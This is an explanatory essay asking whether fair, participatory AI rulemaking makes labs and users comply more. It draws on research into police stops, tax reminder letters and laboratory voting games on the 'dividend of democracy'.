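# Procedural legitimacy of AI rulemaking and its effect on compliance by labs and users

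## What is procedural legitimacy, and why might it make people follow rules?

Procedural legitimacy is the belief that a rule-maker has a right to be obeyed because of how it makes and applies its rules. Social scientists use the idea to explain why people sometimes follow a rule more willingly when they think those in charge made it and applied it fairly. The idea grew out of research on courts and police, and some writers now apply it to artificial intelligence. In AI, the practical question is whether labs (the companies that develop advanced general-purpose AI models) and users would follow a rule more closely if the rule-maker had drafted it in the open and listened to them first.

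A government that wants labs to test each new model for dangerous abilities before release could simply announce a rule. Or it could publish a draft, take comments from labs and users, answer them, and issue the final rule with reasons. The wording might be the same either way. If procedural legitimacy matters, more labs will run the tests properly in the second case, including when nobody is checking.

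### Legitimacy as a belief and as a moral standard

*Critical Responsiveness*, an essay in political philosophy, starts from the questions of why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should. The first is a question for social science. The sociologist Max Weber answered it by treating legitimacy as a belief that subjects hold about their rulers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber thought this belief produced more stable patterns of behaviour than self-interest or habit could.

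Answering the second question requires a moral standard. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. A regulator that understood the risks of biological weapons better than any single lab might meet this standard even if every lab resented it.

Courteous treatment can also lead people to accept practices that may not be justified. Thacher (2019), in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, describes a Chicago police chief who taught officers to explain street stops courteously, which the chief called "selling" the stop. Recorded stops roughly tripled in two years. Courtesy may have made the stops more acceptable to the people stopped, but that doesn't show whether officers should have been making so many. Thacher worries that without moral scrutiny,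 nobody can tell proper deference from manipulation.

Writers on AI use both senses. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) grades governance arrangements against a moral standard, and rates lowest those in which private actors exercise government-like power without democratic authorisation. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses the word to mean the belief, and separates it from alignment, the technical effort to make AI systems pursue the right objectives and behave safely. People can still object to a well-behaved system if they reject its maker's right to choose those objectives. From here on, "legitimacy" means the belief, because only the belief could explain why someone obeys.

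### What people count as a fair procedure

Procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority reaches and applies a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that screens job applicants. The system might recommend people from each group at equal rates but give applicants no way to correct a mistake.

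The psychological research began with Thibaut and Walker, who proposed in 1975 that the fairness of a trial would affect litigants' satisfaction independently of the verdict. They distinguished process control, the chance to present evidence, from decision control, a say over the final decision. Tyler (1988) reports in *What Is Procedural Justice?* that later studies found process control mattered more, or even that it alone mattered. If the same holds for AI rules, a regulator could win goodwill by hearing a lab's evidence without giving the lab a veto. But Thibaut and Walker measured satisfaction, which does not establish that people will comply.

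Tom Tyler, the psychologist most closely associated with the theory, has since organised the subject around four components. Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, describe them for police work, but each has an AI counterpart:

- Voice is the chance to state one's view before a decision. A regulator gives it to labs by taking comments while the text can still change.
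- Neutrality means deciding on the facts under consistent, open rules. An AI provider would show it by publishing its grounds for suspending accounts and applying them to large customers as well as small ones.
- Respect covers courtesy and regard for people's rights. A suspended user might receive a civil notice that names the problem, in place of a bare accusation.
- Trustworthy motives are something people have to infer. A lab may ask itself whether a safety institute (a government body that tests advanced AI) wants its data to find hazards or to help a domestic rival.

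An older list comes from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who proposed six criteria in 1980. The definitions below follow Tyler's summary, and the AI examples are hypothetical.

| Criterion | Meaning | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment across people and over time | Labs with similar models face the same tests |
| Bias suppression | The procedure keeps out favouritism | A reviewer who owns shares in one lab does not judge its rival |
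| Accuracy | The procedure yields decisions of high quality | Officials set a risk threshold from test results, not press reports |
| Correctability | People can get a wrong decision put right | A person re-examines an account that a filter closed |
| Representation | Those affected take part | Users and small developers join the drafting groups |
| Ethicality | The process fits general moral standards | Investigators do not deceive a lab's staff to get evidence |

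Consistency came first in the four studies Tyler found of how people rank these criteria. Tyler's own interviews suggested that what people mean by fairness depends more on the situation than on the kind of person they are. So a ranking from police encounters may not hold for a committee debating how to test a model. *Procedural Justice* (1996) did, however, apply a similar list, with adaptations, to regulated organisations rather than individual citizens.

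### From fair process to compliance

Tyler's theory links fairness to behaviour through a chain of causes. Applied to the testing rule, it runs like this:

1. The regulator acts fairly: it publishes a draft, hears the labs and answers their objections.
2. People at the labs notice, and judge the process fair.
3. They come to believe that the regulator has a right to make such rules.
4. They feel a duty to obey, even where they would have written the rule differently.
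5. The lab runs the tests, and would do so without expecting a penalty.

Versions of the theory divide the chain differently. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, merge the third and fourth steps by treating both trust in the authority and the felt duty as parts of legitimacy. In any version, it helps to distinguish between finding a process fair, accepting the rule, and doing what the rule requires. Evidence that people find a process fair is often much easier to collect than evidence that they do what the rule requires.

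Fair treatment is usually thought to create a duty because it shows people that they are valued members of a group. MacCoun (2005) cites three decades of research in which people cared about process even when the decision went against them. This is hard to explain if they care only about outcome favourability, meaning how far a decision gives them what they wanted.

Given the group explanation, Tyler and Mentovich expect procedural justice to have a weaker effect, or none, where people share no identity with an authority. They recount an experiment in which a researcher wearing either a Berkeley or a Stanford sweater treated Berkeley students rudely. The students' self-esteem fell only when the researcher seemed to be from Berkeley too. A lab may share no identity with a foreign regulator, or a user with a distant company that sets the rules. A lab is also an organisation, so any sense of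 duty has to reach the employees who decide on budgets and release dates.

The third step can also fail. Abiri discusses private companies that imitate public institutions, with written rules, appeals and court-like panels. Such procedures can make individual decisions less arbitrary, but they do not justify the company's power to make those decisions. A user might win a fair appeal and still think the company has no right to set the rule.

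### The deterrence account

The main rival explanation needs no belief about rightful authority. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y the gain from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, and U the value that the offender places on money. If the offender values every dollar equally, this reduces to Y − pf. Breaking the rule pays when the gain is larger than the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size.

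Suppose a lab would save $10 million by skipping the required tests, but has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $50 million. The expected fine is $5 million, so skipping the tests leaves the lab $5 million ahead on average. If the chance of being caught rises to 25%, the expected fine becomes $12.5 million and the lab does better by testing.

The two accounts can be combined, because Becker's model includes a person's willingness to break the law, which can reflect a felt duty to obey. Suppose the lab's managers treat violating that duty as equivalent to a $6 million cost. Adding the original $5 million expected fine brings the total to $11 million, which is more than the lab would save by not testing, so it tests.

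Tyler and Mentovich argue, however, that threats can weaken people's own reasons for obeying. If extra surveillance raised detection to 15% but shrank the sense of duty to the equivalent of $2 million, the total would fall to $9.5 million, and the stricter regime would have caused a breach. Whether figures like these resemble anything in a real lab is an open question. The two accounts differ most clearly when detection is unlikely, where deterrence predicts little compliance and the legitimacy account predicts that some will persist.

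Applying the simple deterrence model to companies requires four further assumptions, according to Scholz's *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (1997): the company is fully informed and maximises its own utility, the law defines misconduct clearly, legal punishment is the main reason to comply, and enforcers detect and punish as well as their resources allow. Laws on a young technology seem unlikely to define misconduct clearly. Scholz also found that American workplaces became safer after inspectors imposed a penalty, though the size of the penalty made little difference. This is probably because inspections drew busy managers' attention to hazards they had overlooked. A consultation on an AI rule could similarly improve compliance without relying on fear or duty, by teaching engineers what the rule requires.

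### Making a rule and enforcing it

An authority can be fair in writing a rule, in enforcing it, or in both. Tyler and Mentovich give the example of smoking bans, which officials may enforce politely and evenly without having asked the people affected whether there should be a ban. In AI, a public consultation on a draft law is part of making a rule, and an appeal against a closed account is part of enforcing one.

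Most of the research, as Tyler and colleagues acknowledge, concerns how police officers carry out existing policies. They cite surveys in which fairness in making policies and fairness in carrying them out each separately raised the legitimacy of the police, but the evidence on rule-making is much thinner. Many proposals for AI, though, are about rule-making, such as open drafting, public input and seats for outside groups. Abiri's programme covers both, since it would place AI rule-setting in institutions the public already recognises and guarantee people a review of decisions. The police research bears more directly on the reviews than on the rule-setting.

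### What the rules are, and what counts as following them

AI rules differ in who writes them and in how much a breach costs.

| Kind of rule | Usual author | Whom it binds | What may follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislature | The companies and users it covers | Fines or orders |
| Code of practice, a voluntary document on how to meet a legal duty | Experts or officials, often with companies | Companies that sign | Closer scrutiny, and a need to show compliance some other way |
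| Technical standard | Standards body | Companies that adopt it, or whose customers insist on it | Loss of a certificate or contract |
| Safety commitment to a government | Government and lab | The lab that agrees | Often only criticism |
| Model specification, a lab's published statement of how its models should behave | The lab | The lab, when it trains its models | Mostly criticism |
| Usage policy | AI provider, employer or school | Users, staff or students | Loss of access, or discipline |

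Model specifications, such as the one Anthropic calls a constitution, are unusual because users never agree to obey them and instead encounter them through what the model will and will not do.

For a lab, compliance also comes in stages. Suppose a voluntary code contains the testing rule. The lab first signs the code, then reports, perhaps by publishing a plan for its tests. Next, staff have to run the tests and hold back any model that fails. Finally, an outsider with enough access verifies that they did. A company can sign quickly and report at modest cost, but following the rule may delay a product worth billions. Fair drafting could plausibly bring in many signatures without changing conduct inside the labs.

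Self-reports are weak evidence of conduct. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates accountability as strained when information depends on self-reporting. Individuals also seem to underreport their own violations. In Tyler's survey in Chicago, all 1,575 respondents denied ever having shoplifted.

### Why a correlation may mislead

Suppose a survey finds that labs which call a regulator fair also break fewer of its rules. Fairness may have produced the compliance, but the same pattern could arise in at least three other ways.

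Reverse causation could explain a link between perceived fairness and compliance. A lab that already runs the required tests will find the rule easy to follow and may think well of the people who wrote it, while a lab that breaks the rule may excuse itself by calling the process rigged. Scholars debated the same question about the US Supreme Court. Tyler and Rasinski held that perceived fairness made people accept unpopular rulings by raising the Court's legitimacy, but Gibson questioned the direction of causation. *Institutional Legitimacy and Procedural Justice* reviewed the exchange and concluded that neither side had conclusive evidence.

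Trinkner et al. (2019), in *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory*, tested this possibility on nearly 400 adolescents whose views of the police had been surveyed up to 31 months earlier. Each read a story in which an officer refuses a teenager a permit to play music in a park. The stories varied in whether the officer listened and whether the police enforced the rule impartially. Listening and impartial enforcement each raised ratings of the officer's fairness and legitimacy. Earlier views of the police did not predict the fairness ratings, which supports the causal direction Tyler proposed. But participants who had reported more delinquency rated the officer as less fair in two of the three comparisons, which hints that behavior may also influence judgments of fairness. The experiment did not test whether legitimacy increases compliance, because participants had no rule to obey.

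A second possibility is that the same factors shape both people's views of legitimacy and their compliance. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, argue that views of fairness and legitimacy build up over a lifetime through family, community, culture and history, and that these influences may also shape obedience. The attitudes of a lab's founders could work in a similar way. If they worry about dangerous AI, the lab might both welcome a safety regulator and test its models thoroughly, however the regulator behaved.

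Voluntary rules add selection effects, which are pre-existing differences between those who accept a rule and those who do not. For example, six of ten labs might already test their models before any code exists. Those six sign because it requires little change, and the other four stay out. Every signatory complies and no other lab does. The six may also praise the drafting process because it produced a rule they already followed. A survey of all ten labs would then find a correlation between perceived fairness and compliance, even though the code caused no extra testing.

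## Does fair treatment by police, courts and tax offices make people obey the law?

Much of the case that fair treatment makes people obey goes back to Tom Tyler's Chicago survey, published in 1990 as *Why People Obey the Law*. Interviewers telephoned 1,575 residents in 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. They asked how fairly the police and courts behaved, whether people should obey laws they disagree with, and how likely lawbreakers were to get caught. They also asked how often respondents had broken six everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and drunk driving.

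In Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law*, people who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after Tyler controlled for their fear of punishment and their moral views. According to Nagin and Telep, the book's founding premise is that such people "are less likely to break any laws", whatever the risk of a penalty.

Tyler interviewed the same people twice, so he could check whether attitudes in the first year predicted offending in the second. But a third factor, such as upbringing, could still have shaped both. His compliance figures also came entirely from respondents' own accounts. Later researchers tried to settle the question with experiments in which officials treated randomly chosen people more fairly than others.

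### Traffic stops in Queensland and Scotland

*Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) reports the first randomised field trial of police using procedural justice in routine encounters with the public. Police in Queensland, Australia, stop drivers at roadblocks for random breath tests, which usually take about 20 seconds. At 30 of the trial's 60 roadblocks, officers followed a longer script based on the four components of procedural justice. They told drivers that the stop was random, explained their concern about drunk driving, asked for views on police work and thanked drivers for their time.

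Drivers received 21,000 questionnaires and returned 13% of them. Those who had heard the script rated the police as fairer. They were also 0.18 standard deviations more satisfied and 0.07 standard deviations more inclined to say they had done what the officer told them. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small. In a later article on the same trial, *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues found that the script also raised ratings of police legitimacy.

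The trial therefore measured attitudes and self-reported cooperation at the roadside, where few people would refuse an officer anyway. It did not track whether drivers later drank and drove. About 18% of drivers who heard the script said the stop had changed their views on drinking and driving, compared with 15% of the others. But CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial*, a US Justice Department review, points out that the wording of the question leaves it unclear which way their views had changed.

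MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried to reproduce the result in Scotland during a Christmas road safety campaign. Scottish police may not breath-test at random, so their stops varied more, and many officers already explained themselves and reassured drivers. Half of the country's 20 road policing units received a list of key messages to include in each stop and a leaflet to hand out. This trial measured only attitudes, using questionnaires, and drivers returned 816 of the 12,431.

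Ratings of fairness and satisfaction improved in the units that carried on as usual, but not in the units using the new messages. The difference was small and statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. The messages had no detectable effect on legitimacy or on general trust in the police.

To find out why, MacQueen and Bradford held nine group interviews with officers from the units that had used the messages (*Where did it all go wrong?*, 2016). Many had misunderstood the aims of the trial because instructions had passed down a long chain of command. Scotland had also merged its eight police forces into one a few months earlier, and officers felt the organisation had treated them unfairly. Some then ignored parts of the experiment. Their behaviour fits Tyler's theory rather well, although interviews after the event can't establish that resentment was the cause.

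Pósch (2018), in *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality*, used the failed trial to test whether any loss of perceived fairness caused by the new messages weakened legitimacy. The resulting article, *Prying open the black box of causality*, uses causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the rest. The method estimates how drivers would have felt after the new kind of stop if they had found it as fair as an ordinary one. The difference between that estimate and how they did feel is the part of the effect that ran through perceived fairness.

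The reanalysis found that lower perceived fairness reduced drivers' sense of duty to obey the police and their belief that the police shared their values. However, the experiment randomized only which units used the messages, not how fair each driver thought the stop was, so a driver's earlier dealings with the police could have influenced both the fairness rating and the sense of duty. Pósch calculated that the result would hold even if hidden influences of this kind were moderately strong.

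*Truly free consent?* (Pósch, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) used the same data to distinguish a duty people willingly accept from a feeling that they have no choice but to obey. Researchers who merge the two in surveys could mistake intimidation for legitimacy. Pósch's thesis, which adds several online experiments, linked the sense of duty to compliance with the law. It also found that fair treatment worked by giving people a sense of personal power, rather than by strengthening their identification with a group, which is the mechanism Tyler's theory would suggest. The Scottish evidence consists entirely of questionnaire answers.

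### Police training and recorded crime

In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022), Weisburd, Telep and colleagues measured crime as well as attitudes. They selected 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and matched 28 patrol officers in pairs. One officer in each pair, chosen at random, took a 40-hour course in procedural justice, and the other had half a day's training in patrolling high-crime streets. Each group then patrolled its own randomly assigned streets for nine months. Observers who did not know which officers had taken the long course rode along on 129 shifts.

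| Outcome | Source | Result for procedural justice training, relative to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment by officers | Observers' ratings | Higher by 0.39 standard deviations |
| Arrests by the officers in the study | Police records | More than 60% lower |
| Police fairness and legitimacy, as residents saw them | Surveys | No significant difference |
| Belief that police harass or mistreat people | Surveys | Lower by 0.47 standard deviations |
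| Crime incidents during the trial | Police records | 14% lower |
| Calls from the public about crime during the trial | Call records | 9% lower, not statistically significant |
| Crime incidents in the six months afterwards | Police records | 10% lower, not statistically significant |

The fall in crime incidents is the strongest result from any of these police trials, because it concerns behaviour rather than opinions. But an incident enters the records only when an officer writes a report, and officers who make far fewer arrests may also record fewer crimes, even if people offend just as often. Weisburd and colleagues reply that the fall was larger than average in Cambridge, where neither group made many arrests. This only partly answers the objection, because the differences between cities were not statistically significant.

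The survey found no rise in legitimacy on the streets where crime fell. Weisburd and colleagues accept that their findings do not support the part of Tyler's theory in which fair treatment reduces crime by raising legitimacy. They suggest that residents may also have been judging officers without the training, who still did roughly 40% to 50% of the policing on those streets. Alternatively, the training may have reduced crime in some other way, perhaps because officers who listened to people dealt better with disputes.

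### Reminder letters from the tax office

Wenzel (2006), in *A Letter from the Tax Office*, provides the clearest test of compliance, because the outcome was a dated entry in an official file. The experiment covered 2,052 Australian small business owners who had missed the deadline for a quarterly tax statement. The tax office sent each of them one of three reminders, chosen at random:

- The standard letter said that the statement was overdue and that penalties could follow.
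- An explanatory letter added reasons, including what taxes pay for and why the office needs penalties.
- A considerate letter added that the office believed in the owner's honesty, knew that times could be difficult and did not want to make things harder.

Both new letters kept the warning about penalties. In a separate test, 199 students had rated each as fairer but less concise than the standard letter.

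About 45.8% of owners complied after the standard letter and 51.4% after the considerate one, a gain of 5.6 percentage points. The explanatory letter did nearly as well, but its advantage taken alone fell just short of statistical significance. If the gentler tone made the office seem soft on latecomers, the effect was too weak to cancel the benefit. An owner's record of filing on time predicted compliance much better than which letter the owner received.

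*Principles of procedural fairness in reminder letters* describes a field experiment with the same three types of letter and may use some of the same data. Its conclusions are more cautious, with the evidence described as "weak and inconsistent" overall, though promising in places.

Wenzel did not ask the owners what they thought of the tax office, so the experiment cannot show that legitimacy explains the gain in compliance. Some owners may have complied to return the office's kindness. Others may have resisted the standard letter because they disliked its tone. Compliance meant sending in the form or telling the office that the business had closed, so the experiment did not test whether the considerate letter made people declare their income more honestly.

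### The dispute over cause and effect

Nagin and Telep argued in 2017 that research had not shown that fair treatment by police makes people more law-abiding, and they reached a similar conclusion in their 2020 update. In their view, a convincing demonstration must show that a policy made officials treat people more fairly, that people then saw those officials as more legitimate, and that they complied more as a result.

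None of the trials above shows all three. The Queensland trial found changes in attitudes but did not record later behaviour. Wenzel recorded behaviour but not attitudes. Weisburd and colleagues measured both and found less recorded crime but no greater legitimacy.

Tyler replied in 2017 that, in Thacher's summary, psychology experiments in other fields indirectly support the theory. Wenzel describes an experiment of this kind, in which a company had to cut pay temporarily and employees stole less where managers explained the cut fully and respectfully. Thacher agrees that such experiments help to some extent. But police have weightier powers than an employer and deal with the same person less often.

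Nagin and Telep's main objection is that one polite traffic stop is unlikely to do much to change views of authority that people have formed over a lifetime. They say Tyler misread them as complaining about a shortage of randomised experiments. They especially doubt that fair treatment reduces theft and violence, since people in nearly every time and place have accepted that the law should forbid them. Most people refrain from assault whatever they think of the police. Their scepticism has less force for tax deadlines and parking rules, which people may not see as moral matters.

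Supporters also argue that the alternative, deterrence, is weak. Tyler and colleagues cite a review that found only a "modest to negligible" relationship between crime and people's estimates of the risk of punishment. They would keep punishment but also try to build legitimacy, partly because constant surveillance is expensive. This may be sensible policy, but it does not strengthen the evidence that legitimacy changes behaviour.

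Thacher also objects that one influential survey counted equal treatment of everyone in the community as procedure, but worse service for minority residents as outcome. Respondents may not have seen the difference, in which case the survey cannot show that process matters more than results. Robert Worden and Sarah McLean used video of real encounters and found that the outcome affected trust in the police much more than the fairness of the officer's observed conduct did.

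### Whether the compliance is deserved

Even if fair treatment increases compliance, Thacher's concern about unjustified demands remains. A person stopped in the street usually cannot tell whether the officer had a good reason, and may take courtesy as a sign that there was one. The psychologist Allen Lind has proposed that fair treatment often works as this kind of mental shortcut. If so, it can lead people to believe a stop was justified when it was not.

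Thacher gives an example from Newark, New Jersey, where the police chief who later encouraged Chicago officers to "sell" their stops had developed the approach. Soon after the chief left, federal investigators concluded that Newark's police managers had no evidence that three-quarters of the department's pedestrian stops were constitutional, and explaining those stops politely would not have made them lawful.

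Authorities can also win cooperation by demanding less. Thacher draws on the historian Wilbur Miller's account of federal agents who enforced liquor taxes in the late nineteenth century. At first, neighbours warned illegal distillers when the agents were coming. The agents gained cooperation once they concentrated on deliberate offenders, offered clemency and limited the property they seized.

In Wenzel's more hopeful view of fair treatment, many people already support the purpose of a tax system, but harsh treatment may make them resentful enough to resist it. A considerate letter could remove that resentment and let them act on their beliefs. Whether this is persuasion or manipulation depends on whether the demand is reasonable, which compliance rates don't measure.

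### How far the findings apply to AI

Among AI rules, the closest parallel to the tax letters is a provider's warning to a user who has breached its usage policy. It too may be a short standard message about a rule that the user did not write. Giving reasons and avoiding accusations would take little effort and might lead a few more people to comply. But the Australian tax office could appeal to roads, schools and hospitals that the reader used. A private company has no obvious equivalent, so experiments on social media platforms are a better guide to how its users might respond.

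The findings are weaker evidence about labs. A traffic stop is a brief meeting between an official and one person, while a lab deals with its regulator for years through lawyers, engineers and executives. Sending in an overdue form also takes a business owner little time, while a safety test could delay a lab's major product. If Wenzel's result applied to labs at all, it would suggest that a considerate regulator receives more reports on time, but not that the tests behind those reports are any better.

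Fairness could also matter more for labs than for drivers. A regulator that deals with the same company repeatedly has more chances to earn or lose its trust. AI rules are new, and many lack the moral backing of laws against violence, so a lab's opinion of the rule-maker may matter more. The Scottish trial suggests that fairness inside the lab matters too. Staff who resent how managers imposed testing may do it badly, even if executives have promised the regulator that it will be thorough.

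All these trials changed how officials applied an existing rule. The drivers had no say in the drink-driving limit, and the business owners had no say in the filing deadline.

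## Do people follow a rule better when they had a say in it?

Economists have studied this question mostly in laboratory games, where they can let some groups vote on a rule and impose the same rule on others. They use the term "dividend of democracy" for the extra cooperation a rule produces when people have voted it in. Most of these games record what people do when money is at stake, so they test compliance more directly than surveys about the police do. However, the sums are small and many players are students.

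### Overriding the vote at random

A simple comparison between chosen and imposed rules is misleading, because groups that choose a strict rule probably contain more cooperative people. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) found a way to avoid this selection effect.

In one experiment, 276 undergraduates at Brown University played a game in groups of four. In each round, the computer paired each student with another member of the group, and both chose whether to cooperate or defect. After ten rounds, the students voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperating partner.

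| Player's choice | Partner's choice | Player's points without the fine | Player's points with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 50 | 50 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 10 | 10 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 60 | 48 |
| Defect | Defect | 40 | 40 |

Without the fine, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, even though both would earn more if both cooperated than if both defected. The fine takes 12 points from a player who defects against a cooperating partner, which makes cooperating the better response to a partner who cooperates, but defecting is still the better response to one who defects.

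Suppose the partner cooperates with probability q. Under the fine, a player who cooperates earns 50q + 10(1 − q) points on average, and a player who defects earns 48q + 40(1 − q). Cooperating earns more only if q is above 30/32, or about 94%, so players have to be almost certain that their partners will cooperate. The fine alone may not make them that confident, so the way the group adopted it could also affect whether they cooperate.

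After the vote, the computer chose at random whether to count each group's votes. If it counted them, the majority decided whether to introduce the fine. Otherwise, the computer chose at random. Players then learned whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, and played ten more rounds. This let Dal Bó and colleagues compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether the group or the computer had introduced it.

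| Players facing the fine | Cooperated when the group had voted it in | Cooperated when the computer had imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Those who had voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Those who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| All players | 72% | 50% |

These figures come from the first round after the vote. The bottom row exaggerates the effect of voting, because supporters made up 76% of players in groups that had voted for the fine but only 52% in groups where the computer had imposed it. The top row is a fairer comparison because it includes only supporters. They all got the fine they wanted, so outcome favourability cannot explain why they cooperated more when their group had chosen it.

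Opponents initially behaved the same in both cases. In some later rounds, they too cooperated more if the group had chosen the fine, partly because they kept meeting cooperative supporters.

Dal Bó and colleagues then estimated the effect of the fine itself, holding the mix of supporters and opponents constant. The fine raised cooperation by about 50 percentage points when the group had voted for it and by about 36 points when the computer had imposed it, so its effect was about 40% larger after a vote.

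Players also learn from a successful vote that others in the group support the fine, which might make them more trusting. To test this, the researchers ran further sessions with 148 students and told players facing an imposed fine roughly how their group had voted. Among supporters who learned that at least two members had voted for the fine, 62.5% cooperated, well below the 82%. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the dividend to this information.

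They suggest that the result may apply to villages, firms and academic departments, and leave open whether it applies to whole countries.

### How often the dividend appears

In a Swiss experiment published in 2006, Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld used a fine that was too small to make obedience profitable. Each member of a group of three received 20 points and could put any number of them into a common pot, which grew by half and was shared equally. The proposed rule told everyone to contribute all 20 points and took 4 points from anyone who gave less. Even after paying the fine, a player who kept everything ended up with 6 points more than they would have had by contributing everything, so compliance depended on goodwill.

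The rule raised contributions much more when the group had voted for it than when the experimenters had imposed it. But groups that voted the rule down contributed less than groups that lacked it for reasons outside their control.

Later results are mixed. *Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (Markussen and Tyran, 2023) lists about two dozen papers that found a dividend and 16 with mixed, null or negative results. Markussen and Tyran conclude that the dividend is not a "stylized fact", meaning a regularity economists can take as established. The count shows that a rule-maker can't rely on a dividend, though it doesn't show how large the average effect is.

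The review describes three ways in which a vote could lead to more cooperation:

- Selection: cooperative people vote for strict rules and would have cooperated more anyway.
- Signalling: voting for a rule tells others that the voter intends to cooperate, and people who cooperate only when others do then join in.
- Motivation: people feel more obliged to follow a rule that they helped to choose.

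Only motivation matches Tyler's theory. In selection, the vote has no effect. Signalling is a real effect, but it changes what people expect of each other rather than what they think of the rule-maker. It would be valuable even if no lab felt a duty to comply, because if several labs voted for a testing rule, each might run the tests now that it expected its competitors to do so.

Signals weaken as groups grow. In an experiment by Thomas Jensen and Markussen, the dividend was much stronger in groups of two or four than in groups of ten. If ten people pass a rule by six votes to four, a supporter paired with another member at random has a five in nine chance of meeting a fellow supporter. Markussen and Tyran say little is known about large electorates. The few labs at the frontier of AI could fit into one of these experimental groups, but their products have millions of users.

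The effect of having a say may also depend on what people expect from authority. When Vollan, Landmann and colleagues, in *Cooperation and Authoritarian Values*, repeated Tyran and Feld's experiment with students and workers in China, cooperation was higher under the imposed rule, which they attribute to the importance of authoritarian norms there. But experiments in Uganda found that people cooperated more under monitors they had elected than under monitors chosen at random, so the benefit of having a say is not confined to rich democracies. Markussen and Tyran think culture matters but acknowledge that nobody knows which parts of it matter.

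### People who lose the vote

Rule-makers have most reason to worry about people who opposed the rule. In *Democracy and Compliance in Public Goods Games*, Gallier (2017) studied them by combining Tyran and Feld's game with the random override. Of 402 participants in Mannheim, Germany, 73% voted for the rule. Some participants who had the rule imposed on them also learned how their group had voted.

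| How the rule came into force | Average contribution of supporters, out of 20 | Average contribution of opponents, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The group voted for it | 16.4 | 14.7 (17 people) |
| The computer imposed it and did not reveal the vote | 17.4 | 9.8 (13 people) |
| The computer imposed it and revealed that most of the group had wanted it | 16.9 | 2.0 (4 people) |

In Gallier's study, supporters of the rule contributed about the same in every case, while opponents contributed most when they had lost a vote that counted. Gallier concludes that people are more willing to follow a rule they dislike if the majority has chosen it. Markussen and Tyran's review reports the opposite, a negative effect of democracy on people whom the majority overruled, but Gallier's figures do not support that reading.

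The evidence for this is thin, though it would be encouraging for regulators if it held up. The largest contrast, between 14.7 and 2.0, depends on four people. Given the margins of error, the gap between 14.7 and 9.8 could be due to chance. Across all participants, Gallier found no significant benefit from having a say.

The findings also differ from those of Dal Bó and colleagues, who found that the dividend initially came entirely from supporters. The games used different fines: the one at Brown made cooperation worthwhile if the partner cooperated too, while the one in Mannheim never did. It is unclear whether this explains the different findings.

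Rules that burden some people more than others may be harder to legitimise with a vote. Gallier describes an experiment by Matthias Sutter and Hannelore Weck-Hannemann in which members of a group had to make different minimum contributions. Those with relatively high minimums gave less when the group had set the amounts by vote than when the experimenters had set them. An AI rule could create the same problem if companies with few dangerous models outvoted the one company that would have to do most of the testing.

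### Rigged, costly and inherited votes

People may follow a rule no better after a vote they consider unfair than after no vote at all. In *Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance*, Apffelstaedt and Freundt (2022) recruited people online in sessions of 100. Participants had to decide whether to share their lottery tickets for a £100 prize with someone who had none. They first voted between a rule asking everyone to share and a rule asking everyone not to. Neither rule carried a penalty or reward, so compliance was voluntary.

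In some sessions the researchers corrupted the election by charging people to vote, paying people to reverse their votes, or excluding people with low household incomes. After a clean election, the rule to share reduced the proportion of people who refused to give by more than 60%. Corruption halved that effect. Imposing the rule without any election reduced it by about as much, so a corrupted election had almost no advantage over an imposed rule. People reacted badly both to losing their own vote and to believing that the result was biased.

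The rule against sharing, by contrast, cut giving by roughly half whether the election was clean, corrupt or absent. People seem to have followed it largely because they expected others to do so. Following it also only meant keeping their own tickets, and a rule that suits people's interests may not need much legitimacy. Safety testing is closer to the rule to share, since a lab spends time and money on it for other people's benefit. If the result for that rule also holds for labs, a lab that thought its rivals had bought influence over a testing rule might comply no better than if a regulator had simply announced it.

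Voting can also be expensive. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues (2026) had 76 online groups of five play a similar contribution game for 25 rounds. Some groups could vote each round on whether the pot should go mainly to high contributors, mainly to low contributors or equally to everyone.

| Voting arrangement | Average contribution, out of 10 | Share of votes not used because people chose to abstain |
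|---|---|---|
| No voting, equal shares | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| Free voting | 7.0 | 2% |
| Each vote costs 1 unit | 6.4 | 27% |
| Each vote costs 3 units | 5.1 | 40% |

When voting was expensive, many players abstained and left it to others to keep rewarding contributors. The experiment does not show whether voting on the sharing rule itself made people contribute more, because no group had the same rule imposed on it. Voters mostly chose to reward high contributors, which gave everyone a reason to contribute regardless of who chose the rule. The abstentions are still relevant to AI rulemaking, where a small developer may not be able to spare anyone to attend drafting meetings.

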